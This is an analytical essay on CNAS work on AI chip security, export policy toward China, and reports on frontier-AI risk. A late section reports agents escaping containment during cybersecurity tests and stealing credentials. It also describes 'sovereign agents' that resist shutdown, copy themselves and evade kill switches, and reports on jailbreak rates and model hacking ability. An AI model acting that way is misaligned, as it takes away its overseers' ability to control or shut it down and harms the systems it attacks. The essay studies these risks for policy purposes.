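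The rollout would start with the step companies could take soonest, sending firmware updates with an early form of operating license to exported chips, especially those going to places with a high risk of diversion. Next, companies would make chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to interfere with them leaves a lasting mark inspectors can find. Later generations would move closer to being tamper-proof, reducing the need for inspections. Tamper evidence should deter a company that fears losing its chip supply, but it would do little to stop a government that has already decided to break the rules openly, as China might in a serious crisis.

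The scheme's weak point is resistance to physical tampering. Manufacturers do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading companies could fix this in 18 months to four years. Had the companies started when the report came out, they would have finished between mid-2025 and early 2028, and replacing the chips already in use would have taken years more. Engineers have since treated the problem as unsolved. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of separate security blocks on each chip, because a firmware version could have a single point of failure.

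Based on this timetable, *Secure, Governable Chips* recommends that the White House set up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data center chips. NIST would also help fund outside research, for example on tamper-proof enclosures. Other agencies would pay people to find flaws, starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of current chips. The State and Commerce Departments would agree on standards with allies.

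"Secure, Governable Chips" proposes that the Commerce Department promise better access to foreign markets to any chip company that builds in a specified set of security features. The department might agree not to extend export controls to new countries, or make it easier to sell to lower-risk customers in China. This would fund research without public money and give the companies, some of which fund CNAS, a commercial reason to support on-chip governance.

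### From operating licenses to location checks

In October 2023, three months before the report, the Commerce Department had already asked for ideas on hardware that could limit the training of dangerous models. It suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from some controls.

The December 2024 working paper recommended starting with the simplest measure, country-level location verification, which it said companies could implement right away. It called for more research on demanding mechanisms, including one that would limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer could not link them into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

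In location verification, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in mainland China. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is but never closer, provided the reply comes from that chip. The method does not give a precise address or show what the chip is doing.

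In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on exported AI chips. The bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. That year the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed officials to explore location verification, according to CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports it.

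The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main requirement, which is that within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require exported chips to have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. On-site audits and signal-based location checks would both qualify, and the department could choose between them. An amendment text that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted the previous August was stricter because it called for a mechanism that permits location verification.

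Either version is much weaker than what Aarne and colleagues proposed. The act would help officials find out that a chip has gone missing, but it would not require anything that stops the chip from working.

### The objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia representatives told him otherwise in private, responding to technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

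Foster wants the bill to pass, so the story needs independent support, which Nvidia has since provided. On November 30 the company announced that it would require customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing to adopt software that can track its processors for US government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. It is fairer to call it untested, because software that works for cooperative customers may not work against smugglers.

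Nvidia also objects to "kill switches" and back doors. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids them, but this overstates the clause it quotes. The clause says that the act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is a good answer to Nvidia because it means the act does not require a kill switch, but the clause does not ban one.

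The objection has more force against the CNAS report. Aarne and colleagues rejected secret monitoring and insecure back doors, and the working paper cites the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency design with a built-in back door, as a model to avoid. But an operating license lets a manufacturer or a government turn off a customer's chip by declining to renew it. Telling the customer beforehand is more honest, but the customer still depends on whoever renews the license. Some foreign buyers would surely prefer a chip that Washington could not switch off, and the report was meant to avoid driving such buyers away from American suppliers. The best reply is that allied countries could put the same mechanism in all the most advanced chips, which would leave buyers with few good alternatives until China makes chips that are good enough.

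The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that hackers could use location features to compromise the systems that the chips power. The risk is real, because any added software can contain flaws, but it is much smaller for a feature that answers a timing signal than for one that can disable the chip.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, thinks the act is too weak. It allows "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise ones, and a company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. The Malaysian case supports this concern, since the smuggler fooled inspectors by leaving the chips in place until the inspection was over.

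*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 outside assessment by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines where location verification can improve enforcement and where it cannot, according to Tavenner. A location check shows only where a chip is. At the December 3 hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in places like Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to the transcript by Hendrix (2026). Those chips would pass a location check. Attestation might reveal more about such use, but the act does not require it.

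### The defense bill

By July 2026, senators planned to get the act through Congress by adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, along with two related measures, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

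Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who needed to approve the three bills. He did so on December 3, shortly before the hearing with Huang. Faisal (2026) reported the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that congressional leaders could release the final defense bill within days. As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. Its chances look good, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. But in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied Congress to remove a similar chip measure from that year's bill.

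### Selling older chips to China

U.S. policy on less advanced chips has also changed. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with U.S. export limits for China. Three months later it let sales resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It now allows, case by case, sales of the more powerful H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell, though Nvidia has stopped selling the H200s it is licensed to sell. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

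CNAS takes no institutional position on these sales, but Janet Egan, until recently deputy director of the Technology Program, has argued against selling AI chips to China. In *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, Egan calls supporters' hope of keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology an illusion. Egan and Lennart Heim also argued in *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* that outright sales reduce the American lead in AI for little benefit. These arguments apply equally to the H200 and other advanced chips.

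Renting chips to Chinese companies would give Washington some of the control that Aarne and colleagues wanted from operating licenses, without new hardware. The chips can stay outside China, and their owner can cut off a customer. But Congress may block much of this renting, because the AI Overwatch Act also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers.

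## Reports on the risks of advanced AI

CNAS researchers at first treated AI as one danger among several. A May 2018 report grouped AI systems with pathogens, computer viruses and radiation as things another country might release by accident, and called for shared controls, reporting systems and treaties (CNAS, 2018). By 2024 CNAS had a separate report on AI, *Catalyzing Crisis*, a primer on AI catastrophes by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers. They wrote it because confused debates made it hard for policymakers to tell which threats were most pressing, according to CNAS (2024).

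Narrower studies followed. Drexel and Withers examined biological weapons later that year, and Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, examined whether AI helps hackers more than defenders. In *Promethean Rivalry*, published in April 2025, Drexel argued that many of the worst AI problems call for cooperation between the superpowers, but that China was unlikely to cooperate much. Four later reports treat frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, as a security risk in their own right.

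### Preparing for an accident

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers asked how the federal government could manage AI's risks without stifling the industry. They wanted it to prepare for more autonomous cyberweapons, wider access to the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and malfunctions that do massive damage. They counted loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, among these risks. They started from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and looked for what it left out.

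The government lacks much of the knowledge it needs about advanced AI. Companies own almost 94 percent of the computing power in the United States and employ most of the people who understand the models. Those models also improve faster than agencies write rules. By the measure Egan and colleagues used, GPT-4 in March 2023 could complete software tasks that take a person five minutes. Two and a half years later, GPT-5 could complete tasks that take two hours and 17 minutes. The best models of late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agency that waits for firm evidence of a danger may therefore have no safeguard ready when that evidence arrives.

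Egan and colleagues argued that managing these risks would help the United States stay ahead. A catastrophe could turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power. Three Mile Island is an imperfect example, since American utilities were already canceling reactors before the accident because of rising costs and weak demand. But Chernobyl fits the argument well, because a Soviet accident damaged the nuclear industry in countries that had never built a reactor of that type. An AI disaster in China might likewise hurt American companies.

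Arguing that safety keeps America ahead was a shrewd way to appeal to an administration that dislikes regulation, but this argument doesn't support precautions that would reduce America's lead.

Egan and colleagues made nine recommendations, most of them about government capacity. They proposed making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office within NIST, the lead agency for AI risks and funding it properly. They called on Congress to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and on officials to write contingency plans, run joint exercises with industry and review incidents afterward. They also wanted the U.S. government to discuss incident response with foreign governments, including adversaries.

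They were more cautious about compelling companies. They expected voluntary information-sharing to prove insufficient as it became more costly for the companies, but asked only for a plan to mandate sharing and testing if that happened. By their own reasoning, they could have asked for the mandate itself, but presumably they thought Washington would not accept one in 2025.

### What Chinese models can do

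*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), published in June, examines models that American regulators cannot reach. It covers seven Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. (Its summary lists Baidu in place of ByteDance.) Many of these models have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware. Remler drew on public test scores, threat reports, the developers' documents and conversations with dozens of experts.

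Remler mainly argues that Washington should ask what Chinese models can do and worry less about how far behind they are. Rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. A Chinese model that could run a cyberattack by itself would be a threat even if an American one could do it better.

The table gives some of the scores that Remler cited.

| Test | Chinese models | Comparison |
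|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing complicated software problems) | About 50% | More than 55% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (software work through a command line) | Kimi K2.5: 50.8%; GLM-5: 56.2% | GPT-5.2: 54%; Claude Opus 4.6: 65% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | DeepSeek-R1: 38.6% | Human average: 22.6% |
| Share of attempts to hijack the model that succeeded | DeepSeek-R1: almost 77% | OpenAI's o1-preview: 27% |

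The first two tests measure software engineering, so they are indirect evidence about war. Remler judged that the Chinese models scored well enough for intelligence analysis and planning but not for wider military use. Large models need too much power and respond too slowly for most weapons, and they work poorly under jamming. However, Chinese military purchasing records show growing use of models from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

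Remler used CyBench, a set of professional-level hacking exercises, to assess models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking could handle straightforward security testing but needed a person's help with multistep attacks. GPT-5 could do some of a midlevel operator's work alone, and Remler expected Chinese models to reach that level sometime in 2026. Anthropic documented a nearly automated campaign by a probably Chinese group that had used its models. An American company can spot hackers on its own service and cut them off, but nobody can do this when hackers run a model they have downloaded.

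The size of the cyber gap is uncertain. Some scores come from standardized tests, while others come from companies that used their own software and ran only some of the tasks. Better supporting software raises a model's score on the same task, so part of the American lead may come from the test setup.

Remler found no Chinese technical paper that mentioned testing for biological risks. This omission is more worrying than the virology score, which measures answers to questions and not laboratory work. Some safeguards collapsed when companies moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On one set of harmful biology questions, the refusal rate fell from 98 to 6 percent for Tencent's models and from 96 to 7 percent for ByteDance's. Refusals recovered after public tests exposed the drop, so Remler suspected that the developers were patching their models to match published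 scores.

These comparisons soon became dated, as the CyBench data end on April 6, 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2. An abridged Chinese translation, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), gives the report's overall estimate of the gap as three to 12 months. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

Officials who watch only the size of the American lead can also miss Chinese progress. When Remler charted the best CyBench scores up to April, the American lead was widening, but Chinese models from Qwen2.5 to Kimi K2.5 had repeatedly raised China's own record.

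Remler first recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The department had published only three, each weeks or months late. Other recommendations include federal security alerts, testing standards for cloud companies that host Chinese models, classified testing by the Energy Department and monthly meetings with allies.

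A model cannot be recalled once people have downloaded it, so an assessment is mainly useful for warning companies that are deciding whether to use it. That is a good reason to do the assessment quickly. Three days is enough to test whether someone can hijack a model, but probably not to learn how much the model would help a weapons program. The department would need to publish a first result quickly and keep testing.

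### AGI and the balance of power

Jacob Stokes developed a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power as artificial general intelligence (AGI) advances in *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in August 2026. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Stokes cautioned that it would not automatically make either country dominant.

Suppose an American company builds AGI a year before any Chinese company does. To turn that lead into military power, the company first has to let the Pentagon use the model. The Pentagon then has to connect it to old software and scattered data, and commanders have to trust it enough to change how they plan. There must be enough chips to run it for thousands of users at once. China must also fail to steal the model or train a cheaper one on its outputs. If any of these steps takes more than a year, much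 of the advantage may be gone before it affects a war.

China could also gain power without having the best model. In Remler's account, Chinese developers release good open-weight models and charge very little for access. On one platform, the price is as low as a seventeenth of the American price, according to Huxiu. As foreign companies build products on these models, switching becomes expensive, and Beijing gains influence over businesses and governments that depend on Chinese technology.

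The last step is the weakest, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing does, and its data need not go to China. Remler replies that the downloaded copy still has the model's flaws and political bias. CAISI asked locally run models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. Between two versions of DeepSeek-R1 released four months apart, the share of Communist Party talking points in the Chinese-language answers rose from 9.3 to 25.7 percent, against at most 3.6 percent for the American models. This is good evidence of bias, but not of leverage over the company that uses the model. Beijing would have more leverage over customers who need updates from Chinese developers or use their online services.

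### Agents outside human control

By March 2026 Egan and Withers were working with Ben Hayum on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) advised CAISI on agent security. That autumn CNAS published the three's *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*.

According to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI agent, they distinguished two ways an agent might escape human control. A persistent agent pursues a fixed goal that it could finish, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) described the worry as agents that never stop.

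The pathway has two levels. At minimal sovereignty, an agent can keep itself running and change its own goals. At expanded sovereignty, it can also acquire resources, spread many copies of itself, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself. Hayum and colleagues called the outcome "proliferation with no kill switch", which suggests why they consider it irreversible. People can switch off an agent on one company's servers, but if copies are running in many countries under many owners, no company or government has the authority to stop them all, and any that survive can spread again.

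Their evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests and attacked real systems. In one incident, OpenAI's agents stole passwords and access keys. The agents in these incidents were persistent at most, because each was pursuing a limited task. The incidents show that containment can fail, a necessary step on the pathway, but not that an agent would then seek its own survival or could pay for its own computing. Hayum and colleagues were bolder about the timing: "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon."

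They want the government to act at several stages. Before release, AI companies would test for these abilities under their safety policies, and developers would work with agencies on isolated test facilities and kill switches. Lawmakers would require transparency and incident reports. This is a firmer position than Egan and Withers took in 2025, when they asked only for a plan to impose such duties. The summer's escapes may well explain the change.

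Congress would also make anyone who releases a sovereign agent liable for the harm it does. Liability should make large companies more careful, since they have money to lose. It would do little to deter a foreign developer or an anonymous user who releases an agent built on a downloaded model.

To deal with agents already at large, Hayum and colleagues proposed a public-private body modeled on the Conficker Working Group, which fought a computer worm in 2009. That group kept the worm's makers from sending it commands, though millions of machines stayed infected. A sovereign agent would not need commands, so cutting it off from its makers would not be enough. The new body would have to find the agent's copies and get the machines' owners to remove them.

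### Whether the race framing adds to the danger

Critics of treating AI development as a race believe that doing so makes AI more dangerous. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a zero-sum view of AI has taken hold in Washington, including at most think tanks, and raises the risk of conflict with China. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* feared that the two countries could drive humanity "off a cliff". If each government believes that the first country to reach AGI wins, the race to the bottom that Horowitz and Scharre feared among militaries could spread to AI development as a whole.

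CNAS researchers have answered parts of this. Drexel accepted that the superpowers need to cooperate but blamed China's "diplomatic intransigence" for the poor prospects of that happening. Drexel also argued that even near-equal capabilities would be hazardous because they would probably cause a race to the bottom in norms (CNAS, 2025). This implies that a clear American lead is safer, which could be true if the United States gives up some of that lead to be cautious. But Egan and colleagues presented risk management as a way to keep the lead, and a government that never feels far enough ahead will not slow down.

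Remler also criticized the "AI race" framing, but for a different reason: it distracts officials from what Chinese models can already do. The proposed policy is still highly competitive. In *Red Lines*, Remler called people who favor cooperating with Beijing on shared AI risks "willfully ignorant" of how the Communist Party uses AI safety, and wrote that the most effective policies reduce China's overall capacity to develop AI. In an August commentary published by CNAS (2026), Remler opposed both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and urged the United States to "go on offense against China's AI developers." (Coefficient Giving, the main funder of CNAS's AI research, paid for *Red Lines*.)

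The editors who introduced the Chinese translation on Huxiu called the report a product of adversarial thinking and said its "security threats" were ultimately a way to lobby for suppressing China. One introduction does not prove that such reports make Beijing move faster. Chinese leaders already had plenty of reasons to want advanced AI, and American companies would be racing one another even if China had no AI industry.

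*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), from the think tank RAND, proposes one alternative to racing. It would put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever path AGI takes, and make the United States more resilient, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Much of *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* and *Sovereign Agents* fits that approach, because incident reports and emergency plans do not threaten anyone. The objection to racing is much stronger against Remler's call to go on offense, because Beijing has little reason to share information about a dangerous model with a government that is trying to cripple the company that made it.

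### Whether slow adoption reduces the danger

Other critics doubt that AI's effects will arrive as fast as its capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had large effects on society, but only as fast as people and organizations could adapt. They also argue that benchmarks are a poor guide to real-world usefulness, since passing the bar exam is only a small part of being a good lawyer. CyBench is a set of exercises, so high scores may likewise overstate what a model would do in a real operation.

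Remler conceded much of this for armies, writing that old software and data systems were a significant constraint and that questions of trust and accountability would slow adoption however well the models scored on tests. But Remler called these "engineering and bureaucratic problems, not fundamental limits". The war with Iran offers some support for that view. Anthropic's Claude models reportedly helped with targeting that enabled strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. However, the American military had spent years preparing its data and software for this, and China's military may need years too.

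Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AGI would quickly change the balance of power between countries. It is less reassuring about hackers, who can start using a new model the day it comes out. The agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 also did not depend on anyone adopting them. In those cases the slow organizations are the defenders: hospitals, utilities and agencies that take months to install a security update. Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience at the center of their policy advice, and the exercises and response plans that Egan and colleagues proposed would be an inexpensive place to start.
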